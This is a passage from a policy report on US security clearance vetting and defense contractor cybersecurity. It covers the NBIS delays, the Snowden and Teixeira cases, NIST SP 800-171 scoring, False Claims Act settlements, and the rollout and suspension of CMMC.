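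The Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems through fiscal year 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, unlike the one it reviewed in 2023, but it does not consider the schedule reliable. When Czyz testified in February 2026, DCSA had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and had not analyzed the risks to its dates. Program officials replied that these methods did not suit their style of software development. GAO's concern is reasonable given the project's record. The council's updated plan in January 2026 pushed back at least 46 percent of NBIS-related milestones.

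DCSA's acting director then promised Congress a detailed schedule by March or April, according to MeriTalk's *DCSA Acting Director Pledges NBIS Schedule by Spring*. A contract notice in SAM Daily (2026) shows that in March the agency hired the consulting firm KPMG to develop the schedule, including the analysis GAO had asked for. The goal is still to complete NBIS by the end of fiscal year 2027.

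Meanwhile, continuous vetting runs on older systems. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed for a 2025 report said the delays had disrupted their efforts to introduce it. The next stage of continuous vetting for people in national security jobs, planned for fiscal year 2028, also requires new NBIS features.

### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances when they leaked large amounts of classified information. Vetting failed at different points in the two cases.

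Snowden, who worked for National Security Agency contractors, gave journalists classified documents in 2013. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million. USIS, the firm that OPM later dropped, had reinvestigated him in 2011. A federal review, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in August 2013, found that the investigators had not verified his account of a past security violation or thoroughly examined a trip to India that he had failed to report. They also got little information from anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

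The poor work on Snowden's case may not have been unusual. The Justice Department accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012 without properly reviewing them.

The investigation was therefore the step that failed, but a better investigation might not have stopped him. An old violation and an unreported trip would have raised questions, but he might still have kept his clearance, and people can hide a political motive from an investigator. He was a systems administrator with unusually wide access to files. The agency responded to his leaks by requiring two people to carry out certain administrator tasks, a control that works even if vetting has missed something.

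Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received his clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified documents with an online chat group in 2022. His high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats. An adjudicator could reasonably have denied him a clearance for that, but under SEAD 4 adjudicators also consider a person's age at the time.

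The more obvious failure came after he received his clearance. In September 2022 his superiors learned that he had been taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month they ordered him to stop looking into material he did not need. A colleague saw him viewing unrelated intelligence again in January 2023. The FBI arrested him that April, after the documents had spread across the internet. In December 2023 the Air Force inspector general concluded that some members of his unit had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that a proper report could have shortened the leak by months.

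Teixeira's case also shows a limit of continuous vetting, which the Pentagon had already extended to its whole cleared workforce. Automated checks can find an arrest or an unpaid debt, but not a notebook in an airman's pocket or a post in a private chat group. The program depended on colleagues to report such signs, and those who saw some of them didn't report them.

### Does vetting work?

Two famous leakers among millions of cleared people are weak evidence that vetting is useless, because the public learns about people who passed and then leaked but not about spies who never applied because of the investigation. DCSA also cannot know how many of the applicants it rejects would have betrayed a secret.

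This reply is sound, but it does not show that vetting works, because defenders of a useless program could also credit it for spies who never appeared. A fair test would compare similar people with and without vetting, but no government is likely to give secrets to an unvetted group. Continuous vetting is easier to study, because officials can count the alerts that reveal something nobody had reported. However, finding an unreported arrest does not show that a leak was prevented.

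Spies are also so rare that most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test would be innocent. In 2003 the National Research Council illustrated this problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who all take a polygraph. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A background investigation draws on more kinds of evidence than a polygraph, but it has the same problem. If adjudicators resolve every doubt against the applicant, they will turn away many people who would have kept the secrets.

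Some good candidates also drop out before anyone judges them. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process. These people are hard to count, and so are the spies the process deters.

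## NIST SP 800-171 and the years of self-attestation

People can handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) without a clearance, so its protection depends mainly on how contractors secure their computers. The Department of Defense has had contract rules for this since 2013, but for most of that time it let companies judge for themselves whether they complied.

### From the CUI order to DFARS 7012

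The executive order that created CUI in 2010 put the National Archives in charge of the program. The Archives keeps a public registry of the kinds of information that qualify, sorted into 20 groups such as defense, taxes and privacy. Defense contractors mostly deal with controlled technical information, technical data with a military or space use, such as engineering drawings and source code.

The order did not specify how companies should secure their computers. An early version of the Pentagon's clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), covered only technical information and listed minimum controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog for the government's own systems. In June 2015 NIST published the first version of SP 800-171, a shorter list for organizations outside the federal government. Its only purpose is to keep CUI confidential, so it includes little about keeping systems running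 through an attack. The Pentagon rewrote its clause that year to require the new list.

The current clause, the Department of Defense's *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), applies to CUI that a contractor receives from the Pentagon or produces for a contract. The contractor must include the same clause in its agreements with subcontractors that will handle CUI. If it stores CUI with an outside cloud provider, it must ensure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the government's "Moderate" baseline for cloud services. A contractor can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer for an exception if it thinks a requirement does not apply or has an equally effective alternative.

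Contracting officers include the clause in all Pentagon contracts except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. Civilian agencies have no common equivalent. The government proposed one in January 2025 and was still reviewing public comments a year later, according to Sheppard Mullin's *What a Year! Cybersecurity Recap and 2026 Forecast for Government Contractors* (2026).

### The 110 requirements

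Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, published in February 2020, has 110 requirements in 14 families. The descriptions below draw on a summary in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

| Family | Requirements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Limit who can use a system and what they can do on it |
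| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff about security risks and their own duties |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Record what users do and review the records |
| Configuration management | 9 | Keep hardware and software in a known, secure state |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Confirm the identity of users and devices |
| Incident response | 3 | Detect, contain and report attacks |
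| Maintenance | 6 | Control repairs and the tools and people involved |
| Media protection | 9 | Protect drives, disks and paper that hold CUI |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before they get access, and protect systems when they leave |
| Physical protection | 6 | Guard buildings and equipment |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Look for weaknesses and fix them |
| Security assessment | 4 | Check whether the protections work |
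| System and communications protection | 16 | Protect information in storage and in transit |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Fix flaws, block malicious software and watch for attacks |

Most of the requirements in NIST SP 800-171 are about machines. Only two concern whether staff are trustworthy or what happens when they leave, and neither involves anything like a clearance investigation.

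The individual requirements are short. These six are typical:

- Limit the number of failed attempts to log on, so that an intruder cannot keep guessing passwords.
- Use multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a token, for anyone who logs on over the network.
- Either block programs on a list of forbidden software or allow only programs on a list of approved software.
- Encrypt CUI on phones and other mobile devices.
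- Keep records that trace each action to an individual user.
- Divide duties among employees so that one person cannot do serious harm without an accomplice.

The requirements in NIST SP 800-171 often leave the details to the company. The one on limiting failed login attempts, for example, doesn't specify a number. This lets a university and a machine shop follow the same list, but it also makes compliance easier to claim and harder to dispute. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and lock accounts after three failed attempts. The chief information officer's office refused, arguing that the regulation on controlled unclassified information prohibited the Pentagon from adding such requirements. The inspector general disagreed.

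A company also has to keep two documents. The system security plan describes which computers hold CUI, how they connect to other systems, and how the company meets each requirement. The plan of action lists the requirements the company has not met, and how and when it will meet them. A machine shop might record in its security plan that it stores drawings on only one server, and in its plan of action that it will encrypt staff laptops by June.

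### Reporting an incident

Suppose the shop discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has copied files from that server. It has 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to report the incident to the Pentagon through a website. It must identify which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, and check other parts of its network they may have entered. If it isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

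A company might hesitate to report an attack that could expose its own failings. The Pentagon tries to reduce this fear by prohibiting contracting officers from treating a report by itself as evidence that the company failed to provide adequate security (Department of Defense, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, 2026). The protection is limited because officers can still consider the incident as part of an overall assessment.

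### Why Revision 2 is still in force

NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, together with *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (2024), a guide for checking compliance. The revision has 97 requirements instead of 110, mainly because NIST merged many of the old ones, so the lower number does not mean less work. NIST added three families of requirements, covering planning, buying systems and services, and supply chain risks. It also left blanks in some requirements for agencies to fill in, such as how many failed logons should lock an account. The values agencies choose could settle disputes like the one over passwords.

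DFARS 7012 required contractors to follow whichever version of NIST SP 800-171 was in effect when the Pentagon invited bids. Revision 3 would therefore have applied automatically to new contracts, as a legal alert on Mondaq explained. Shortly before Revision 3 was released, the Department of Defense (2024) told contracting officers to specify Revision 2 instead, saying it needed time to align the mechanisms that support the requirements.

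The Pentagon had designed the coming CMMC program around Revision 2. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the regulation that now contains the scoring method, also refers specifically to that version, so the Pentagon would have to amend its regulations to switch. In April 2025 it published the values it would use to fill in Revision 3's blanks, but its July 2026 instructions still set Revision 2 as the baseline. Contractors therefore have stable requirements, but they are following a list that NIST has replaced.

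### How the score works

Until 2020 the Pentagon had no standard way to express how much of the list a company had put in place. That June it published the current version of a scoring method, the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020). A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met:

- 5 points if the gap could let an intruder seriously exploit the network or remove CUI
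- 3 points if the effect on security is specific and confined
- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect

Suppose a company loses 5 points for not controlling the use of removable drives. It loses 3 points each for leaving CUI on phones unencrypted and for not limiting who can read the CUI on its backup disks. It loses 1 point each for letting users recycle old passwords, reassigning old usernames too soon, giving no training on insider threats, and never testing its response to an attack. Its score is 110 − 5 − (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 95.

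The lowest possible score is −203. Forty-four requirements are worth up to 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. These add up to 313 points, and 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, has no point value because an assessor cannot calculate a score without a plan to review.

A company usually gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement. If it has given multifactor authentication to three-quarters of its staff and plans to finish next month, it has not met that requirement, though it loses 3 points instead of 5 if it has at least covered remote users and those with special privileges. It also loses 3 points instead of 5 if its encryption lacks the required government validation. It loses no points for a temporary problem with a protection that was already working, such as a software update that invalidates the protection's certification, if it is properly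 fixing the problem.

The score is a reasonable guide to how much work a company has left, but it doesn't reliably show how easily someone could steal from it. A company that meets every requirement except the one on removable drives scores 105, yet the Pentagon warns in its scoring document that this gap "could result in massive exfiltration of CUI". Another company could score 95 because of fifteen minor gaps and be harder to steal from.

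The Pentagon also rates its confidence in each score. It has "Low" confidence in a company's own score, "Medium" confidence if trained government staff have reviewed the security plan, and "High" confidence if they have also examined evidence that the protections exist. That evidence might include recent network scans and a demonstration of how employees log on.

Contractors that accepted DFARS 7012 promised to follow NIST SP 800-171 but at first did not have to file a score. An interim rule began requiring one for contracts awarded after November 30, 2020. Companies could comply by assessing themselves and posting the result in a Pentagon database, and the rule set no passing score.

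### The 2018 theft from a Navy contractor

In January and February 2018, weeks after the deadline for implementing NIST SP 800-171, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The *Washington Post* reported the theft that June, citing American officials. The data included plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile, signals and sensor data, and information about submarines' cryptographic systems. The data was on the company's unclassified network, although officials said it could count as classified when combined.

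Public accounts do not identify which requirements the company had failed to meet, so the theft is weak evidence about the requirements themselves. One five-point requirement is to monitor inbound and outbound network traffic for signs of attack. Good monitoring might have caught a transfer of that size, but a skilled intruder can spread it over weeks or disguise it as ordinary traffic.

On June 8, 2018, the day the *Post* published its story, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine contractors' security.

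### What auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) describes deficiencies at all nine contractors the auditors tested. Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, and seven did not enforce strong passwords. Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect CUI on removable drives.

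Some companies had decided that a requirement was unnecessary or too expensive. A system administrator at one contractor said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another thought their building's strong physical security made it unnecessary, though physical security does little to stop someone from logging on from another country with a stolen password.

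The auditors were at least as critical of the government. Contracting offices had no process to verify a company's security before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI, and they often failed to mark CUI or tell contractors what kind they were receiving. The Pentagon therefore did not know how much of its information contractors held. At a tenth contractor, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the company nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

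The auditors did not choose a statistical sample, so these results do not give a failure rate for the 12,075 contractors on their list. But finding problems at all nine contractors would be surprising if most companies were following the rules.

A later audit of ten universities and research companies had similar results. Four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, five did not protect CUI on removable drives, and two did not encrypt their workstations, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022). The 2020 rule on scores did not cover these contractors' existing contracts, so the inspector general recommended that contracting officers check older contracts too. The Pentagon's contracting policy office objected that this would be expensive and require new rules and negotiations.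 The inspector general replied that contracting officers already had the authority.

Between 2018 and 2023 the inspector general issued five audits covering 29 contractors. Four of the five found weak passwords or missing multifactor authentication, and four found vulnerabilities that contractors had not identified or fixed in time. The audits made 116 recommendations about these weaknesses. In October 2023, 24 recommendations on how contracting officials oversee compliance were still open, some of them after four years.

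These audits also help explain why self-attestation failed. Some companies misunderstood the requirements or judged them too costly, and the government gave them little reason to reconsider. A company that spent money on full compliance could lose a contract to a cheaper competitor that only promised it.

### False Claims Act cases

The False Claims Act lets the government sue a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. If a contractor bills the Army knowing it lacks security the contract requires, the bill may count as a false claim. A court can award three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim as of 2023. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report their employer. In October 2021 the Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative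 to bring more of these cases over cybersecurity.

The clearest example of a false score is MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts in a settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower who brought the lawsuit received $851,000.

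MORSECORP had failed to meet 78 percent of the requirements, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), which also noted that the settlement mentions no breach. The government therefore did not need to show that anyone had stolen anything. The settlement was the first of its kind over a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outside assessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025).

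The Justice Department has announced settlements with other defense contractors and universities, several of which did not admit liability:

| Contractor | Date | Sum | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Did not meet requirements or properly carry out its plans to fix the gaps |
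| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Did not meet requirements and left a false score in place |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system for defense work |
| Aero Turbine and its private equity owner | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Did not meet requirements and gave a foreign software company access to sensitive files |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked antivirus tools in a laboratory and submitted a false score |
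| Logzone | June 2026 | About $500,000 | Reported a nearly perfect score that a Pentagon audit contradicted |

The Logzone case appears in Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). A larger settlement involved a different NIST standard, SP 800-53. Alston & Bird reported that Health Net, which helped run the military's health insurance program, and its parent company Centene agreed in February 2025 to pay $11,253,400 while denying the allegations.

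Such cases are becoming more common. MORSECORP's was the ninth settlement since the initiative began and only the third about NIST SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Sheppard Mullin counted nine cybersecurity settlements in 2025 alone, worth $52 million. That was still less than one percent of the $6.9 billion the government recovered under the False Claims Act that year.

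### Can lawsuits replace inspection?

Lawsuits have some advantages over inspections. They cost honest companies nothing, while every company has to pay for an outside audit. An employee who works with a network every day may notice problems that a visiting assessor would miss. The threat of triple damages also gives executives a reason to read a score carefully before they sign it.

But a company's chance of facing a case is small. Even if all nine settlements in 2025 had involved companies among the roughly 80,000 that the Pentagon expected to need an outside audit, only about one in 9,000 would have settled. Investigations that end without a settlement may deter some other companies, and a single large payment can worry a whole industry. The size of these effects is hard to know because nobody has measured whether contractors' security improved after these cases.

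Lawsuits are also slow. MORSECORP lacked some required protections from January 2018 to February 2023 and did not settle until March 2025. The government can recover money after a false claim, but that would not undo the theft of a missile design. An inspection before the contract would have given the company a chance to fix its network before it received the Army's information.

The False Claims Act also addresses only part of the problem, because it covers companies that know their claims are false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. A small company that honestly misunderstands a requirement may be just as easy to hack as one that lies, but it would probably not be liable. The MORSECORP case could discourage some companies from hiring a consultant, since a bad assessment would become evidence against them if they did nothing about it. The rule against deliberate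 ignorance reduces this temptation but probably does not remove it.

The Pentagon suspended its plan for mandatory outside audits in July 2026 and has since relied on self-assessments and "select Government-led assessments", as described in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. The accuracy of self-reported scores therefore matters more, and Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warned contractors that the change may increase their legal risk.

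Lawsuits are a useful supplement to inspection but a poor substitute, partly because they often depend on what inspections find. A consultant's assessment exposed the gap in MORSECORP's score, and a Pentagon audit exposed the gap in Logzone's. With fewer outside assessments, the Justice Department would have to rely more on whistleblowers, and many small contractors may not have an employee who knows the 110 requirements well enough to report a violation.

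## The making of CMMC, 2019 to 2025

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to replace self-attestation with checks. Congress supported the change in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors. The Pentagon then took almost six years to make CMMC a contract requirement.

### From five levels to three

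The first version sorted security practices and management processes into five levels. The Pentagon issued it in an interim rule in September 2020 and planned to phase it in over five years, starting on November 30. GAO reported that the Pentagon expected CMMC to cost about $6.5 billion a year.

The interim rule drew about 750 public comments, and in March 2021 the Pentagon began an internal review. That November it announced a revised program with three levels. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the simplification to concerns about the complexity of the first framework. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the program, describes the main changes. The revised program used only requirements from NIST standards and guidelines. It let a company with a few minor gaps win a contract if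 it closed them soon afterward. Companies that held only federal contract information could assess themselves, as could some companies with CUI.

Self-assessment made the program cheaper but gave up part of its original purpose, because most companies in the defense supply chain would not need an outside audit. Most of these companies hold less sensitive information, so the Pentagon at least focused its checks where a theft would do more harm.

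### Two rules and four more years

The revised program had no legal force until the Pentagon wrote it into regulations, and that step caused most of the remaining delay. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) explains that the program needed two rules. The program rule, 32 CFR Part 170, sets out the levels and the assessment procedure, and the contract rule contains the clauses that make contractors follow them. For each rule, the Pentagon published a draft, took public comments and answered them.

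| Rule | Draft | Final version | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program rule | December 26, 2023 | October 15, 2024 | December 16, 2024 |
| Contract rule | August 15, 2024 | September 10, 2025 | November 10, 2025 |

Some companies volunteered for certification once the program rule was in force. The contract rule made CMMC compulsory for companies that wanted certain contracts. Contracting officers had to look up each bidder in a Pentagon database and could not award the contract to one without a current CMMC status at the required level. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt.

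The Pentagon had considered two other deadlines. One was bid submission, but many companies might not have had time to get the status by then. The other was after the contract award, but a winning company might then have failed its assessment and delayed a weapons program.

Ninety-seven people and organizations commented on the draft contract rule, according to the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025). The draft would have made contractors notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security". Several commenters said the phrase was unclear, and the Pentagon dropped the notification requirement because contractors already had to report cyber incidents under DFARS 7012. The Pentagon refused a request to give new bidders more time to become certified.

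### What each level requires

CMMC's first two levels add ways to check existing security requirements but no new requirements. Level 2 has two versions. In one, the company assesses itself, and in the other, it hires a CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization (C3PAO), a private firm authorized to do the assessment.

| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
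| Level 2 (self) | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company, every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | The same 110 | A C3PAO, every three years |
| Level 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | A C3PAO, then the government, every three years |

The Pentagon office that needs the product chooses the level. It considers how important the program is, how likely someone is to steal the information, and how much harm a weakness could cause.

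A contractor must pass the requirement on to its subcontractors, but sometimes at a lower level. If a missile maker has a Level 3 contract and sends CUI to a parts supplier, the supplier needs only a Level 2 certification from a C3PAO unless the Pentagon directs otherwise. This saves small suppliers a lot of money, but a foreign intelligence service might find some of the same program's information behind weaker defenses.

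### NIST SP 800-172 and advanced attackers

NIST published SP 800-172 in February 2021 as a supplement to SP 800-171. It is meant to protect against advanced persistent threats, which are attackers with great expertise and resources who keep trying over a long period and adapt to the defenses. State intelligence services are the usual example.

The Pentagon selected 24 of the publication's requirements for Level 3 and filled in blanks that NIST had left for agencies. The full list is in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A Level 3 company must, for example:

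- run a security operations center at all hours, though some staff can be remote or on call
- have a team that can respond to an incident within 24 hours
- search its network for intruders who have slipped past the existing defenses
- test its defenses at least once a year by trying to break in
- make computers prove their identity to each other cryptographically, where possible, before they connect
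- check that essential software is genuine, for instance by verifying its digital signature
- isolate systems physically, logically or both
- assess and monitor the risks from its suppliers

Several of these requirements assume that a skilled attacker will sometimes get in, so the company has to find the intruder and limit the damage. This improves on NIST SP 800-171, which offers less once the ordinary protections have failed. But some of the wording is loose. For example, a company can meet the isolation requirement with software controls, without disconnecting any computer from the internet. Only one of the 24 requirements deals directly with doubts about an employee, and it requires the company to protect its systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access to CUI.

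The Department of Defense said Level 3 aims to reduce the risk from such attackers, a more modest goal than stopping them. It expected few companies to need this level at first, and its cost estimates assumed four Level 3 assessments in the first year and 50 in the second.

Government assessors from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, assess companies for Level 3. A company must first obtain a Level 2 certification with no remaining gaps. The assessors can recheck any of the 110 basic requirements and stop the assessment if they find the company no longer meets one.

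### A Level 2 assessment, step by step

Suppose a machine shop that makes submarine parts needs a Level 2 certification from a C3PAO. The shop first decides which parts of its network the assessors will examine. The assessors check the server that stores the Navy's drawings and the workstations that open them against all 110 requirements. They also check the firewall that protects these machines, but only against the requirements relevant to its function.

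The shop's computer-controlled milling machine receives CUI but may be impossible to secure fully, so the assessors review how the shop manages the risk and don't test the machine against the other requirements. Some office computers could hold drawings, but company policy forbids staff to use them for that. The assessors do a limited check of these computers if the paperwork raises doubts. The payroll computers are outside the boundary if the shop has separated them from the systems that hold CUI.

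A tight boundary saves money because the shop has fewer computers to secure and the assessors have fewer to examine. But the certificate doesn't cover the rest of the shop's network.

The C3PAO sends at least two certified assessors. They mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and the shop must satisfy every part of a requirement to meet it. Draft policies do not count as evidence. If the shop fails a requirement, it can submit better evidence up to 10 business days after the active part of the assessment ends, provided the assessors have not yet delivered their report.

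The shop must keep its evidence for six years. It also computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and the C3PAO uploads the hashes to a Pentagon database. If the government later suspects fraud, it can use the hashes to check whether the shop has altered the evidence.

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements gets final status. One with gaps can still get conditional status, which is enough to win a contract, if it scores at least 88 of 110 points (80 percent). It can postpone only requirements worth one point, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks government validation, which carries a three-point deduction. It cannot postpone certain basic requirements, such as having a security plan or escorting visitors.

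These conditions correct a weakness of the score. A company that scores 105 fails if its only gap is control of removable drives, because that gap is worth five points. A company with fifteen one-point gaps can get conditional status if the rules let it postpone fixing all of them.

The shop then has 180 days to close its gaps. A C3PAO returns to check only the requirements the shop failed. If any remain unmet at the deadline, the conditional status expires, the shop cannot win new contracts that require it, and the Pentagon can use the usual remedies for a broken contract. If the shop succeeds, its final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status.

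A senior company official must affirm after each assessment, and every year after that, that the company still meets the requirements, or its CMMC status lapses. The affirmation covers the long periods between assessments, when a company might replace its servers or neglect its monitoring. Crowell & Moring warned that it also creates a risk under the False Claims Act for companies that stop checking their compliance once certified. If the Pentagon doubts a company's status, it can send DIBCAC to reassess the company, and DIBCAC's findings override the certificate.

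### Who assesses the assessors

The Pentagon relied on private firms to audit contractors because it could not do the audits itself. Its own assessment team, DIBCAC, had assessed only 357 organizations by the time of the October 2024 rule. Roughly 80,000 companies would need an outside audit every three years, or nearly 27,000 audits a year.

A single body, the Cyber AB, authorizes and accredits the C3PAOs under a contract with the Pentagon. A related organization trains and tests the assessors. An assessor needs at least three years of experience in cybersecurity and one in assessment or audit, while a team leader needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. People with this experience are in demand elsewhere, so the supply of assessors could not grow quickly.

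The Pentagon applied parts of its clearance system to this new industry. Assessors undergo a background investigation based on the SF-86, though the investigation does not give them a clearance. DCSA examines each C3PAO for FOCI, and DIBCAC assesses the C3PAO's own network against the 110 requirements. A C3PAO learns the weak points of many defense companies, which makes it an attractive target for a foreign state.

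The harder problem is that a company chooses and pays its own C3PAO. A strict C3PAO might lose customers to a lenient one, as can happen with financial auditors. The program has several protections against this. Assessors cannot assess a company they helped prepare for CMMC in the previous three years. A certified assessor from outside the team must review the quality of each assessment, and people who leave the accreditation body's board must stay out of CMMC work for a year. These rules address obvious conflicts but cannot remove a C3PAO's interest in being hired again. The threat of a government reassessment is probably the stronger deterrent, if DIBCAC has enough staff to conduct them often enough.

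### What the Pentagon expected it to cost

The Pentagon estimated that the revised program would cost about $4 billion a year, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*. The estimate for the first version was much higher, at $6.5 billion, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different periods and price years. The Pentagon had raised some of its assumptions about each company's costs after commenters said the original figures were too low. The total probably fell because many more companies could assess themselves.

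The Department of Defense gave these estimates for one company over three years, including the yearly affirmations:

| Assessment | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (self) | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | $104,670 | $117,768 |

An outside audit would therefore cost a small company about $67,000 more than a self-assessment. The C3PAO's fee, which the Pentagon estimated at $31,234, is less than half of the difference. Most of the rest pays for the time managers and consultants spend preparing for the assessment and taking part in it.

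These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. The Pentagon reasoned that contractors should already have paid for that under DFARS 7012. This is legally correct, and it would be odd to blame CMMC for the cost of meeting an earlier obligation. But the inspector general's audits suggest that many companies had not met it, so their total costs could be much higher.

The 24 additional requirements at Level 3 were new, so the Pentagon included the cost of meeting them in its estimates. It expected a small company to spend $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterward, and a larger company to spend $21.1 million and then $4.12 million a year. The assessment itself would cost the small company less than $13,000 over three years.

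### The four planned phases

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, partly to give the C3PAOs time to hire and train assessors:

- Phase 1, from November 10, 2025: new contracts require self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. The Pentagon can ask for a C3PAO certification in some cases.
- Phase 2, from November 10, 2026: contracts begin to require C3PAO certifications where the information calls for them. The Pentagon can delay this until it extends a contract, and can start to require Level 3.
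- Phase 3, from November 10, 2027: the Pentagon requires C3PAO certifications for all contracts that call for them, including when it extends contracts awarded after CMMC took effect. It also introduces Level 3 generally.
- Phase 4, from November 10, 2028: CMMC applies to all contracts that involve the protected information, including extensions of older ones.

Even on this schedule, certification would have started slowly. In its cost estimates, the Pentagon assumed 517 C3PAO assessments in the first year and 2,599 in the second, with new companies entering over seven years. Officials also had wide discretion over which contracts to include during the first three years, and Crowell & Moring pointed out that the contract rule did not explain how they would choose. Companies could not be sure when they would need a certificate, and those that waited for a firm date risked losing a contract.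 The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 four months before it was due to begin.

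## CMMC begins and is suspended, 2025 to 2026

CMMC became a condition of some new Pentagon contracts on November 10, 2025. The first phase changed little for most companies because they could qualify by assessing themselves, as many had done since 2020. Phase 2 would have changed much more by making outside audits mandatory.

### Phase 1

Pentagon offices introduced the requirements at different speeds. By March 2026, the Air Force, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Navy's ship and aircraft commands were including CMMC levels in invitations to bid. Some invitations already required a certificate from a C3PAO, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

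Few officials had taken the Pentagon's training on the program. By September 2025, 267 people had finished the introductory online course, according to GAO. The program office wanted about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the intended audience, to take it within a year.

Some large contractors moved faster than the Pentagon. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that receive CUI to prove by July 30 that they were certified, if the Pentagon's contract required certification. Lockheed Martin let suppliers skip its cybersecurity risk survey if they reported a Level 2 assessment, even a self-assessment.

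Large contractors also spread the requirements to companies that may not have needed them. The Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. But *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work involved no CUI, in case they later had to share some with those suppliers. A supplier of simple steel brackets could therefore face 110 requirements instead of 15.

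### Certificates and assessors

About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from C3PAOs by August 2026, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the program's accreditation body. The number had grown quickly, according to vendors' summaries of the Cyber AB's earlier figures. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) lists 269 successful assessments by July 2025, and Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* gives 932 certificates in February 2026, 36 of them conditional. The total passed 1,000 in March.

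From late March to mid-August, C3PAOs issued about 200 certificates a month. Auditing roughly 80,000 companies every three years would have required more than ten times as many.

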